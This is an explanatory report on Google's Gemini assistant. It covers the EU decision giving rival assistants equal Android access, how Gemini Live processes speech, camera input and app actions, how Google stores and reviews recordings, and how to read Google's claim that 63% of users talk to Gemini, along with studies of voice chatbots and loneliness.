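About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices. They can install ChatGPT, but the European Commission found that many of the functions that make an assistant convenient were almost exclusively available to Gemini. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 functions, and the table shows those closest to everyday use.

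| Android function | What a rival assistant could do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Wake word | Start when the owner says its name, even with the screen off | No |
| Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Open over whatever is on the screen | No |
| Live data from the screen, camera and microphone | Follow what the owner is looking at or hearing | No |
| Suggestions based on context | Show a flight number when someone asks about it in a message | Yes |
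| Actions in other apps | Send an email or order a meal | Yes |

Google has until 1 August 2027 to provide these functions. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. Each assistant still needs the phone owner's permission to use a function, and Google may not make access depend on whether the assistant is the default.

Certification applies to the five of the 11 functions that give an assistant the most access to personal data or control over the phone. Google has to publish the final conditions by 1 May 2027 and decide on each application within four weeks. The Commission says independent bodies will also certify assistants.

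The legal analysis *Keeping the Gate* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026) criticises this arrangement because Google would help decide which of its competitors qualify. Google also approves the independent certifiers, and it can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users. Some of the conditions are hard to test, such as whether an assistant has "advanced reasoning capabilities". The criticism is strongest for actions in apps, where an uncertified rival could answer questions about dinner but could not place the order. The April draft had no certification system, and its deadlines fell in early 2027.

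The decision is binding, but it isn't a finding that Google broke the law, and this type of proceeding can't lead to a fine. Phone makers can still install assistants, choose the default and charge for the position. Google could therefore continue to pay Samsung for Gemini in Europe while giving ChatGPT equal access to the wake word.

### Google's objections

When the proceedings opened in January, Google replied that Android was open by design and that new rules often served competitors' grievances more than consumers. In April it called the draft an "unwarranted intervention" that would raise costs and weaken privacy and security, according to The Star's *EU tells Google to open Android to AI rivals* (2026). The Commission responds to the objection about costs by saying that the rules apply only to what a phone's hardware can already do. Manufacturers wouldn't have to add the chip needed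 to listen for a wake word to a phone that lacks it.

Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, its response to the final decision, argues that AI assistants already have safe access to Android because phone makers help to vet them. This claim and the Commission's finding that Gemini alone has most of this access could both be true, because the Commission was describing assistants that people install themselves, while a phone maker can give an assistant special permissions before selling the phone. A small company without a deal with a phone maker such as Samsung would still be at a disadvantage.

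The security concern is reasonable because an assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could do serious damage if it were malicious or if someone took control of it. Apple raised a more ordinary problem in its response to the draft (2026). Assistants that listen for wake words can record people by accident, and this could happen more often with several of them listening at once.

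Google appealed to the EU's General Court in September. *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google's warning of "irreversible harm" was about a separate order to share search data with competitors, not the Android functions. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, so the 2027 deadline stands unless the court intervenes.

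### Whether defaults extend Google's search monopoly

Google's critics say it is repeating what it did with search. It has money from search advertising to pay for defaults, an operating system on billions of phones, and popular products where it can promote Gemini. Two contributors to ProMarket, who submitted a brief to the American appeals court, argue that Mehta was wrong to expect AI start-ups to keep Google in check, because Google could build Gemini into its own products, including its search page. Mehta had given the rise of these start-ups as a reason for milder remedies.

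Google can point to ChatGPT, which reached a billion weekly users without being the default assistant on Android phones. It also argues that integration is useful in itself. Someone who is cooking, for example, wants to set a timer without first choosing between five companies' assistants. WLF's *United States v. Google LLC* (2026), a summary of a brief supporting Google, objects that the judgment regulates AI markets in which no court has found a violation.

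ChatGPT's success is good evidence that an assistant can attract a huge audience without Google's defaults, but weaker evidence that defaults don't matter, because ChatGPT had a head start and was famous before Gemini had a phone app. A company launching an assistant in 2026 has neither advantage. Google's willingness to pay Samsung for placement also suggests that it expects placement to affect which assistant people use.

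Gemini's growth since the American remedies took effect doesn't settle the question either. The app evidently didn't need new exclusive contracts in the US to keep growing, but Google could still pay for installation, and people kept the phones they already had. The US also has only about 340 million people, so most of Gemini's one billion monthly users must live elsewhere.

### What equal access would change

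Marta, the imaginary phone owner in Spain, became a monthly user by holding down the power button and asking for a timer. Suppose that by late 2028 she has also installed ChatGPT, and each assistant can respond to its own wake word.

Gemini would still come installed on her phone and could still be the default. But with her hands covered in dough, she could start ChatGPT by voice from across the kitchen as easily as Gemini. Today, the convenience of "Hey Google" is a reason to use Gemini even for someone who prefers ChatGPT's answers.

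The power button is different because one press normally opens one assistant. It isn't among the Commission's 11 functions, perhaps because Android already lets owners choose another default assistant in the settings. Marta could assign the button to ChatGPT, but she would have to know about the setting and bother to change it.

Equal access might reduce Gemini's daily use long before it affected the monthly total. For example, suppose 100 people set a timer with Gemini every day. If 20 of them switched to ChatGPT's wake word, but 15 of those 20 still opened Gemini with the power button once a month, Gemini would lose nearly 20 daily users but only five monthly ones.

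A different default would probably have a larger effect, because it would also reach people who never install a second assistant. If Samsung sold OpenAI the right to be the power button's default assistant for a year, owners of its new phones would get ChatGPT unless they changed the setting. Neither the American judgment nor the EU decision prevents such a deal, but OpenAI would have to outbid Google.

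## How spoken conversation with Gemini works

There are three ways to speak to the Gemini app, and the 63% of users who "talk directly" to it could be using any of them:

- To dictate, someone taps the microphone in the app and speaks instead of typing. The words become text, and Gemini answers them like a typed prompt.
- A spoken command starts with "Hey Google" or a long press of a button. The person asks for one thing, such as a ten-minute timer, and Gemini does it or gives a short reply.
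- Gemini Live is a continuing conversation. The microphone stays on, so people can ask follow-up questions, interrupt an answer or show Gemini something through the camera.

Dictation is the simplest of these because it needs only speech recognition, which converts speech into text. The app's microphone has accepted more than 70 languages since June 2026, according to Android Authority's *The Gemini app's mic just got a major upgrade for multilingual users*. On Macs, people can also dictate with a newer recognition model, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. Android Authority later reported that it detects over 85 languages automatically. Developers can also give it a list of specialised words, such as the names of animal medicines for a vets' dictation program.

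### From the microphone to the model

Suppose Marta, the imaginary phone owner in Spain, has dough on her hands and asks, "Hey Google, how long should this loaf bake?"

Marta's phone stays in standby until it detects "Hey Google". Wake-word detectors are usually small programs that run on the phone and compare sound with the pattern of one phrase. They use little power, and the phone doesn't have to send everything people say in the kitchen to a server. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a recording may begin a few seconds before activation, so the phone presumably keeps the most recent sound while it waits. Marta could also hold down the power button instead of saying the wake word.

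Google describes the next steps in most detail for its Live API, which lets outside developers use its live voice models in their own software. The Gemini app may differ in some details, and a single command like Marta's may not go through the same model as a Live conversation.

The Live API lets software send audio while the person is still speaking. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* gives the standard format as 16,000 measurements of the sound per second, each stored in 16 bits. That is 32 kilobytes a second, so a five-second question is about 160 kilobytes.

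The system also has to detect when Marta has finished speaking. A voice activity detector distinguishes speech from silence, and a long enough silence ends her turn. If she says "How long should this loaf bake if..." and pauses to read the flour packet, a detector that waits for only a short silence will cut her off, and Gemini will answer half a question. Requiring a longer silence delays every reply. Developers can adjust how readily the detector registers the start or end of speech, but no setting suits both a fast talker and someone who often pauses to think.

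### A chain of models or a single one

Engineers have two main ways to turn a spoken question into a spoken answer. The older design is a chain of three programs. A speech recogniser converts Marta's speech to text, a language model generates a written reply, and a speech synthesiser turns the reply into audio.

The chain lets engineers replace one part without touching the others and read the text between steps to find where a mistake began. But each step takes time, and an error in the first carries through to the last. The text also loses the speaker's tone. If a user burns a loaf of bread and says "Well, that's just great", the language model receives only the words and may take them as sincere.

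In the newer design, a single model takes in and produces audio. It can use tone, pace and laughter as well as words, and it doesn't have to wait for two other programs. But a wrong answer is harder to trace, because there is no intermediate text to show whether the error came from recognizing the words or interpreting them.

Google uses the newer design, known as native audio, for its live models. Google's *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5* states that Gemini "reasons and generates speech natively in audio". Google previewed native audio output for Gemini Live when it launched the Pixel 10 in August 2025, and 9to5Google later reported its release on Android and iPhones. People could then ask Gemini to speak faster or slower, or in a cowboy accent.

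Developers can still request a written transcript of both sides of the conversation. The transcript is an extra output, so its presence doesn't mean that the model worked from text.

Gemini Live has run on at least three models in 2026:

- Google released Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in March. Wu and Ding (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, wrote that it could follow a conversation for twice as long as the previous model.
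- Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking took over in September, as reported by Li (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep*.
- Gemini 4 Live followed on 2 December, when it was announced by Li and Crew (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*.

Google's guide describes native audio output as a feature of its latest models and names the first two. The announcement of Gemini 4 Live doesn't explain how the model works internally, but a return to the chain would be surprising.

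These models can also "think", or work through intermediate steps, before they answer. Extended Thinking can do this in the background while the conversation continues. If Marta asks for a week of meals that avoid nuts and use up her leftover flour, Gemini could tell her right away that it is working on a plan and give her the plan later.

### Speed and reasoning

People notice even short silences in conversation, so a voice model has less time to compute a reply than one that answers in writing. The table shows the published figures for three live models.

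| Model and setting | Time before it starts to speak | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal thinking | 0.96 seconds | Big Bench Audio | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high thinking | 2.98 seconds | Big Bench Audio | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | Over 1 second | Tau Voice v2 | 65.1% |
| Gemini 4 Live | 0.39 seconds (thinking level not given) | Tau Voice v2 | 79.6% (high thinking) |

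On Big Bench Audio, a set of reasoning questions asked aloud, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live got about one question in 25 wrong, but three in ten wrong when it answered two seconds sooner. The figures come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as reported in The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet*.

Tau Voice v2 tests whether voice agents can complete complex tasks. McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times*, describes Gemini 4 Live's score as about a 14% improvement, but the score rose by 14.5 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 22%. If the score is the share of tasks completed, Gemini 4 Live still fails one task in five.

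The model may not achieve its two best results at the same time. Google gave the 79.6% for high thinking but didn't say which thinking level produced the 0.39-second delay. The delay is also measured only to the first sound, which may not be the answer. Li and Crew explain that when a request needs several steps, the model acknowledges it immediately and does the work in parallel. A reply such as "Let me check" after 0.39 seconds makes the conversation feel faster, but Marta may wait just as long for her baking time.

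App users may also see a different improvement from the one Google reported, because the company compared Gemini 4 Live with the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Live, but the app had been using the Extended Thinking version.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 90.8% on ComplexFuncBench Audio, which tests whether a model can use several software functions in the right order. Google DeepMind (2026) reports 71.5% for the December 2025 version and 66.0% for the September 2025 version. But Google made the recordings by converting written prompts into synthetic speech, so the test is weak evidence of how well the model handles people who mumble or change their minds halfway through a sentence.

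Scale AI's Audio MultiChallenge test includes the interruptions and hesitations of real conversation. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 36.1% on it with high thinking and 26.8% with minimal thinking. The test on which the model scored 90.8% measures different skills, so interruptions and hesitations can't explain the whole gap between 90.8% and 36.1%. Still, the lower score is probably a better guide to how the model would handle a long conversation in a noisy kitchen.

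None of these results shows whether Gemini reasons worse about speech than about text. To find out, testers would have to ask the same model identical questions in both forms and give it equal time to think. Otherwise, a lower score for speech could reflect the shorter thinking time, as in Big Bench Audio. Typing has an advantage for difficult calculations because people will wait ten seconds for a written answer but may assume after ten seconds of silence that a voice assistant has stopped working.

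### Interruptions and background noise

The voice activity detector also runs while Gemini is speaking. If Marta cuts in with "No, I meant the small loaf", the server cancels and discards the rest of the reply. The app has to stop the audio playing on her phone and discard any that has arrived but not yet played.

This can leave the model with a record of the conversation that includes words Marta never heard. The server keeps everything it had already sent to her phone, according to Google's guide, and audio can arrive faster than it plays. If she interrupts just before hearing "and cover it with foil", the model may later respond as though she had heard it. This is an inference from the Live API documentation, and Google may have dealt with the problem in the app.

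Interrupting Gemini also cancels any pending request to other software. Saying "stop" can therefore prevent an action that hasn't started, but it can't take back a message Gemini has already sent.

Background noise makes all of this harder. Google's *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* reported that the model had become better at distinguishing relevant speech from traffic or television. Television is the more difficult case because a detector can mistake its speech for the user's.

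Other people in the room cause a similar problem. If Marta's partner asks her where the scissors are, Gemini should stay quiet. Google offers developers a setting called proactive audio, which makes a model respond only to speech directed at the device, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API*. The model has to work out from the audio whether someone is talking to it, and "Where are the scissors?" could be a question for Marta or for Gemini.

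### Languages, accents and dialects

Google's live models choose the language of their replies automatically, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live supports over 90 languages. People can also mix languages when they dictate, without changing any settings. For example, someone in Delhi can ask "Kal ka weather kaisa rahega?", a Hindi question about tomorrow's weather that uses the English word "weather".

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, while a dialect can also have its own words and grammar. Google demonstrated its work on dialects at its developer conference in May 2026, where Gemini Live spoke Haryanvi. Haryanvi is closely related to Hindi and common in the north Indian state of Haryana. In August, Google said it would add more than 60 regional dialects "soon", as Li reported.

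Gemini is meant to understand these dialects as well as speak them, according to Business Today (2026). A farmer who speaks Haryanvi at home can probably make himself understood in standard Hindi, but with dialect support he could use his ordinary words instead of adjusting his speech. This could help older people and those with little schooling the most, who are less likely to be comfortable in the standard language.

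Gemini 4 Live added voices with local accents from the US, the UK, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil. The voices change only how Gemini sounds, so choosing a British one won't improve its speech recognition for a user with a Glaswegian accent.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) lists some weaknesses in a related model, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, which translates speech aloud. Its language detection "can struggle with non-native accents, similar languages, or rapid language switches". The model's voice can also change after a long pause or stay the same when several people speak in quick succession. Gemini Live uses a different model, so it may not have the same faults. But confusion between similar languages would be a particular problem for dialects such as Haryanvi, because they have so much in common with their neighbours.

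That document gives no error rates for particular accents. The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, which compares a transcript with what the person actually said:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words spoken

If Marta says "Set a timer for fifteen minutes" and the recogniser writes "fifty" instead of "fifteen", one word in six is wrong, an error rate of about 17%, and the timer is useless to her. If it wrote "Set timer for fifteen minutes", the error rate would be the same, but she would get the timer she wanted.

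The measure fits the older chain of programs better than a native audio model, which can answer without producing a transcript. A fairer test of Gemini Live would have speakers with many accents make the same requests, then count how many it carried out correctly. If it succeeded for 95 of 100 speakers from Madrid but only 80 of 100 from rural Andalusia, an average for all Spanish speakers would hide the gap.

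### How the camera and a shared screen work

When someone turns on the camera in Gemini Live, the model may receive a series of still pictures rather than continuous video. The Live API accepts at most one picture per second, alongside the audio. Developers can send it a live view of a screen as well as a camera feed.

One picture a second is enough for many everyday tasks. The man with the dripping tap can hold his phone still while Gemini identifies the part. A washing machine's error code or a form on a shared screen will also stay in view. Fast movement is harder to capture. If someone asks why her tennis serve keeps going into the net, the pictures may show her arm before and after the stroke but not the moment she hits the ball. The app may use a different rate from the one in the developer documentation.

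Google has also given developers a preview of a feature it calls proactive video, in which Gemini 4 Live speaks when the scene changes. Aira, a company that connects blind people with human interpreters over live video, is testing it with a small group. Its prototype describes a person's surroundings and, in one demonstration, detected a cloth that had fallen. One of the hardest problems for this use is deciding when to speak, because describing every passing car would soon become unbearable, but failing to mention an approaching bicycle could be dangerous.

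### How speech becomes an action in another app

A model can't set a timer by itself. When Marta asks for one, the model produces a short structured instruction, known as a function call, that specifies the action and the duration. The app or another program carries out the instruction and returns the result, and the model then produces a reply confirming that the timer is running.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had to wait for the result of this process before it could respond, but the newer Gemini 3.8 Live can keep talking in the meantime. A developer can choose whether the model interrupts itself to give the result, waits for a pause or doesn't announce it.

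One of the two main ways the Gemini app reaches other apps is through Connected Apps, which exchange information with Gemini directly. They include Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Google Workspace. In August, Google let people manage their inboxes hands-free in Gemini Live, according to its monthly summary.

The other method is screen automation, in which Gemini operates an app through its screen, much as a person would. It takes screenshots to see what is there. This is the feature that Google says works in more than 40 apps. The August announcement gave no limits, but Search Engine Journal found these in Google's help page and in a footnote to an earlier announcement:

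- The feature was in beta, meaning that Google was still testing it with the public.
- It worked only on the Pixel 10, the Samsung Galaxy S26 series, the Galaxy Z Flip 8 and the Galaxy Z Fold 8.
- It was available only in the US and South Korea, in English and Korean, and not on the Pixel 10 in South Korea.
- Users had to be at least 18 and have a personal Google account.
- All the listed phones could order rides, food and groceries. Shopping for other products, booking travel and buying tickets required a Z Flip 8 or Z Fold 8.

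These rules applied in August 2026, and Google may have extended the feature since. Marta couldn't have used it in Spain with any phone. A 30-year-old in Chicago with a Galaxy S26 could have ordered dinner through it but not bought concert tickets. Most of the app's one billion monthly users therefore couldn't use one of the main features in the announcement.

Google also tells users to supervise the automation closely and interrupt it when necessary. It warns them not to use it in emergencies or for tasks involving sensitive information. The need for supervision makes the feature less hands-free than it sounds. A driver can ask for a pizza aloud, but someone else should watch the screen to check that Gemini orders the right number.

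### What Google does with the recordings

Google's rules depend mainly on a setting called Keep Activity. The table shows the May 2026 version of the privacy notice for personal accounts.

| | Keep Activity on | Keep Activity off |
|---|---|---|
| How long Google normally stores a conversation | 18 months, or 3 months, 36 months or indefinitely if the user chooses | 72 hours |
| Does Google use transcripts to train AI models? | Yes | Only if the user sends feedback |
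| Does Google use audio, Live video and shared screens to train AI models? | Only if the user turns on a separate setting or sends feedback | Only if the user sends feedback |
| Can people review conversations? | Yes, to improve services and for safety | Yes, for safety and to handle feedback |

With Keep Activity on and the other settings unchanged, Google may train its models on what Marta said to Gemini Live but not on the sound of her voice. If she later turns on the separate audio setting, it also covers recordings Google has already stored.

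Some reviewers work for outside companies. Google removes the link to the user's account before sending reviewers a conversation, but the content can still identify someone, for instance if Marta gives her name and address while ordering flour. Google keeps reviewed conversations for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

Screen automation gives users less privacy than screen sharing in Gemini Live. When Keep Activity is on, reviewers can look at the screenshots Gemini takes during automation, and Google uses them to improve its services. Google doesn't do this by default with screens shared in Live. Both the screenshots and the shared screens can include anything visible at the time, such as a home address or a message from a friend.

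Accidental activation can record people who never meant to use Gemini. If a character on television says something that sounds like "Hey Google" while Marta and her partner are arguing about money, the recording may include a few seconds of the argument from before the phrase. If Gemini responds, the rules in the table apply as they would to any other request. When Keep Activity is on, Google also uses transcripts of such recordings to reduce accidental activations.

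Marta can find and delete the recording on her account's activity page if she knows it exists. Her partner can't, because the recording belongs to her account. For Live conversations, Google asks users to get other people's permission before recording them, but users can't do this if they don't know a recording has started.

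## What the 63 percent voice figure shows

Google says 63% of users "now talk directly to Gemini, including more 'voice only' users". This figure measures how many people speak to Gemini, not how much they speak. The 63% includes both someone who asked aloud for one timer and typed 200 questions and someone who never types.

Some journalists read more into the figure. Whitehead (2026), for example, called voice "the Dominant Way People Use It" in the headline of *Gemini Passes 1 Billion Monthly Users*. For that to be true, people would have to speak most of their prompts, or most people would have to speak more than they type. Google published no figures on either.

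Google also didn't say what period the 63% covers. A monthly share would probably be higher than a daily one, because it would include people who speak to Gemini only occasionally. If the 63% covers a month, it corresponds to about 630 million people.

It is also unclear what counts as talking "directly". Spoken commands and Gemini Live almost certainly count, and dictating a prompt with the app's microphone probably does too. But many people dictate with their phone keyboard's microphone, which turns the speech into text before the app receives it, so Google may well count them as typing.

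Google doesn't define "voice only" either. It could mean people who spoke every prompt in some period, or it could include people who speak and also send photos. Search Engine Journal reasonably took Google's wording to mean that this group is growing, but its share of all users could still be shrinking. For example, if voice-only users had been 5% of the app's 650 million users in October 2025 and 4% of its billion in August 2026, their number would have risen from 32.5 million to 40 million.

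The word "now" suggests that the 63% has risen too. Google published no earlier figure to compare it with.

### From users to prompts

Suppose 1,000 people each send ten prompts a month. If 630 of them speak one prompt and type nine, and the other 370 type all ten, then 63% of users use voice, but only 630 of the 10,000 prompts, or 6.3%, are spoken. If the 630 people spoke every prompt, 63% of prompts would be spoken.

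The share can also fall outside that range, because some people send far more prompts than others. In every row of this table, 63% of users talk to Gemini:

| What the 630 voice users do | What the other 370 do | Spoken share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Speak once, type nine times | Type 50 times | 2.5% |
| Speak once, type nine times | Type ten times | 6.3% |
| Speak ten times | Type ten times | 63% |
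| Speak 20 times | Type ten times | 77% |

Whitehead's headline would be right in the last two rows. It would be wrong in the first two, where all 1,000 people type and nobody mainly speaks, because more people would type than speak. Google has not published the share of Gemini's users who type.

The 63% figure is good evidence that many people regularly speak to Gemini, or at least have done so. It can't show whether voice is the main way people use the app.

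### Figures for prompts and searches

Google had published a more useful figure four weeks earlier. In *How Gemini is speaking the language of Southeast Asia*, Chadha and Saini (2026) reported that voice commands, photos and video uploads accounted for more than 40% of prompts in the Gemini app in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Voice alone accounted for 10% of prompts.

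The 10% probably leaves out people who ask aloud about a photo, since those prompts combine voice with something else. The total spoken share is therefore likely between 10% and a little over 40%, and probably well below the top of that range, because the 40% also seems to include photos sent with a typed question. Most prompts in these six countries were typed or came with a picture, even though almost three quarters of requests came from mobile devices, where speaking is easiest.

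If 10% of all prompts were spoken, the 630 voice users in the example would speak an average of 1.6 of their ten prompts. That is closer to the 6.3% row than to the 63% row.

Southeast Asia may differ from the rest of the world. Most of the regional data in Google's *Hi Southeast Asia, how can I help?*, a web page for the same study, dates from January to March 2026, and voice use there may have grown by August. Google may also leave short commands such as "set a timer" out of its count of prompts, which would make the spoken share too low.

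By comparison, more than one in six US searches in Google Search's AI Mode use something other than text, according to Google's May 2026 report *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.* That share includes images and video as well as voice, so voice alone must account for less. Image searches were among the fastest-growing kinds, and Google gave no growth rate for voice. In a blog post, Google described the result more loosely as more than one in six "searches in the U.S.", which readers could easily take to mean all of Google Search.

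The table puts these figures beside two that count users.

| Who and where | Date | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app, no country given | August 2026 | Users who talk to Gemini | 63% |
| Gemini app, users of Indian languages | 2024 | Users who rely on voice | Over 40% |
| Gemini app, Southeast Asia | July 2026 | Prompts that use only voice | 10% |
| Gemini app, Southeast Asia | July 2026 | Prompts that use voice, photos or video | Over 40% |
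| AI Mode, US | May 2026 | Searches that use voice, images or video | More than one in six |

The percentages for voice are much higher when Google counts users than when it counts prompts. This may be because many people speak occasionally but type most of the time. The table can't prove that, because the groups and dates also differ.

The best-known data on voice use in ChatGPT comes from *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT researchers. They followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode for three months and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Because the researchers selected the 6,000 for their heavy use of voice, the sample can't show what share of ordinary ChatGPT users ever speak to it.

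### The parents and the camera

Google also said that "busy parents" are 43% more likely to use voice for everyday tasks, but it did not give the rate for the users it compared them with. If 10% of those users use voice for everyday tasks, then about 14% of busy parents do, a difference of about 4 percentage points. If 50% do, the figure for busy parents is about 72%, a difference of about 22 points.

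Google didn't explain how it identified busy parents, either. It might have surveyed users, or inferred who was a busy parent from their accounts or from what they asked Gemini. If it looked for prompts about school runs and bedtime, it would have found parents who already use Gemini for everyday tasks, and they could easily differ from other parents. The figure is plausible, since someone carrying a toddler has a good reason not to type, but it is too vague to show how many parents use voice.

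One in five Gemini Live interactions also use the camera or a shared screen, which Google said was especially popular with students and people doing home repairs. Unlike the 63%, this is a share of Gemini Live interactions, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of Gemini's users, or a fifth of those who talk to it, have used either feature. If 50 people had 100 Live interactions, one person could account for all 20 that used the camera or a shared screen.

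The result also depends on what Google counts as an interaction. Search Engine Journal treats it as a whole session. If the man asks Gemini 20 questions in one session and turns on the camera for two of them, he has used the camera in 100 percent of his sessions but only 10 percent of his questions.

### Why people speak to Gemini

There are several likely reasons why so many people talk to Gemini, and Google has not published data that would separate them.

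The first is habit. People who set timers and alarms by voice with Google Assistant, many of them since years before Gemini existed, could carry on doing so when their phones switched to Gemini, and one spoken timer may be enough to put someone in the 63%. In a presentation on voice in India, based on sources from 2019, Google reported that 60% of users used voice assistants on their phones. Google didn't specify who these users were or how often they spoke, so the similarity to 63% may be a coincidence. Still, it would not be new for a majority of users to speak to their phones sometimes.

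Google announced the 63% figure more than three weeks before it began removing Google Assistant from Android phones. If habit explains much of that figure, the share has probably risen since.

Comparing Android users with iPhone users, whose side button opens Siri instead of Gemini, would help test how much of the 63% figure comes from old Google Assistant habits. If 65% of Android users and 60% of iPhone users talked to Gemini, those habits could explain little of it. They would probably explain a lot if the figures were 68% and 20%.

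Some people speak to Gemini because their hands or eyes are busy. A driver asking for directions can't safely type, and a cook with dough on her hands would rather not. Google's figure for parents fits this explanation, but the company has not published how much voice use happens in cars or kitchens.

Language is another common explanation, and most of the evidence for it comes from India. In 2024, Google's *Bringing AI to every Indian across our products* reported that over 40% of people who used Gemini in Indian languages relied on voice. Typing Hindi on a phone can be slow because its script has many combined characters that don't fit on a small keyboard. In its presentation on India, Google said that speaking is three times faster than typing and that most Indians, being multilingual, find it easier.

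India also has more Google voice search users than any other country, according to Google's *Supercharging Search for India*. This is weaker evidence than it appears because India has more than 1.4 billion people, so it could have the most users even if the average Indian used voice search no more often than the average Brazilian.

India can't account for most of the 63% either. Sensor Tower's estimate for January 2026 implies that about 16% of Gemini's monthly users were in India. If that share held in August and every Indian user talked to Gemini, they would contribute about 16 of the 63 percentage points.

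Southeast Asia gives another reason to doubt that language explains voice use. Chadha and Saini say people there are "bypassing keyboards" because they can use their own languages comfortably. Nearly 70% of prompts in the region are in local languages, including 87% in Thailand and 89% in Vietnam, but only 10% of the region's prompts use voice alone. Being able to use their own language may encourage people to speak, but evidently most still don't speak most of the time. Google could test the explanation by comparing the same people's prompts in two languages. If bilingual users in Delhi spoke 30% of their Hindi prompts and 10% of their English ones, language would be a likely reason for the difference.

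The last explanation is that Gemini has become better at conversation. Google released the speech model Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in March 2026, early enough to have affected voice use by August. Google's *Search Live comes to more Indian languages* (2026) reported that the model also allowed the company to offer spoken conversation in Search in every language and country where AI Mode was available. But without a figure for voice use before March, nobody outside Google can tell whether the model had any effect on it.

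Some improvements came too late to affect the 63 percent figure. *Regional voices are rolling out in the Gemini app* (Joshi, 2026) announced 66 regional voices on 16 November, and Gemini 4 Live arrived in December.

Habit and the need to keep their hands free probably explain more of people's voice use in the 63% figure than better models do. A person needs to give only one short command to be counted, and Google Assistant could handle short commands years ago. Better models are more likely to affect how long people talk, which the 63% doesn't measure.

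### How voice affects the people who use it

The main experiment on voice tested ChatGPT, not Gemini. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. Some had personal conversations, others had non-personal ones, and the rest could talk about anything. This made nine combinations, with about 109 people in each if the groups were equal. The researchers then compared four outcomes:

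- Loneliness.
- How much people socialised with other people.
- Emotional dependence on the chatbot.
- Problematic use, meaning use that resembles an addiction.

According to MIT Media Lab, the researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Participants rated themselves on all four outcomes.

The reported result for voice changed between versions of the paper. In March 2025, the researchers wrote that voice at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users. In the revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report "No significant effects" from the assigned conditions. People and the chatbot behaved differently across conditions, but this didn't lead to a detectable difference in loneliness or dependence.

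The revised result is safer to rely on, but it doesn't prove that voice and text have the same effect. A trial with around 330 people using each mode could miss a small difference, and four weeks may be too short for some effects to appear.

The clearest pattern was that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whether they spoke or typed. Those who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially attracted to it also tended to be more dependent on it. But the researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so heavy use might make people lonelier, or lonely people might use ChatGPT more because they have more free time.

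Later research suggests that both can happen. The psychologists Folk and Dunn studied more than 2,000 people over twelve months, 404 Media reported. People who felt emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and those who used them more felt more isolated four months later, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Following people over time helps show which change came first, but it can't rule out another cause, such as a divorce that led to both.

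The trial by Fang and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, so it couldn't test whether using one was better or worse than not using one. Two other randomised trials did include such a group:

- At the University of British Columbia (UBC), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The chatbot helped no more than the journal.
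- *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games. The trial lasted 21 days, had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, as summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

Neither trial compared voice with text, so they can't show whether hearing a voice makes people more attached.

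All this research concerns conversation, often about personal matters. It has little bearing on someone who asks Gemini to set a timer. It matters more for people who talk to Gemini Live for company, but Google's 63% figure includes both groups, and Google has not published how many people are in the second group.

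## How often people use Gemini, for what, and who pays

The only public counts of the Gemini app's daily users come from evidence in the American search case, which put them at 9 million in October 2024 and 35 million in March 2025. Monthly users almost quadrupled over those five months, from 90 million to 350 million, but the ratio of daily to monthly users (DAU/MAU) stayed at 10%, so the average user was using the app no more often.

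Multiplying the ratio by 30 gives the number of days a month the average user opens the app, so a ratio of 10% means three days.

### Daily use in 2026

The ratio of daily to monthly users rose by about 42% in the year to July 2026, because daily users tripled, according to Pichai, while monthly users rose about 2.11-fold (3 ÷ 2.11 ≈ 1.42). Google rounds its monthly figures, so the true increase could be from about 35% to 58%, even if "tripled" is exact.

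Google has not published the daily count for July 2025 needed to turn this into a number of people, so the table shows the results of two assumptions. Both are inferences, not Google's figures.

| Assumption about July 2025 | Daily users, July 2025 | Daily users, July 2026 | DAU/MAU, July 2026 | Average days of use a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of daily users as in March 2025 | 35 million | 105 million | 11% | 3.3 |
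| Same 10% ratio as in March 2025 | 45 million | 135 million | 14% | 4.3 |

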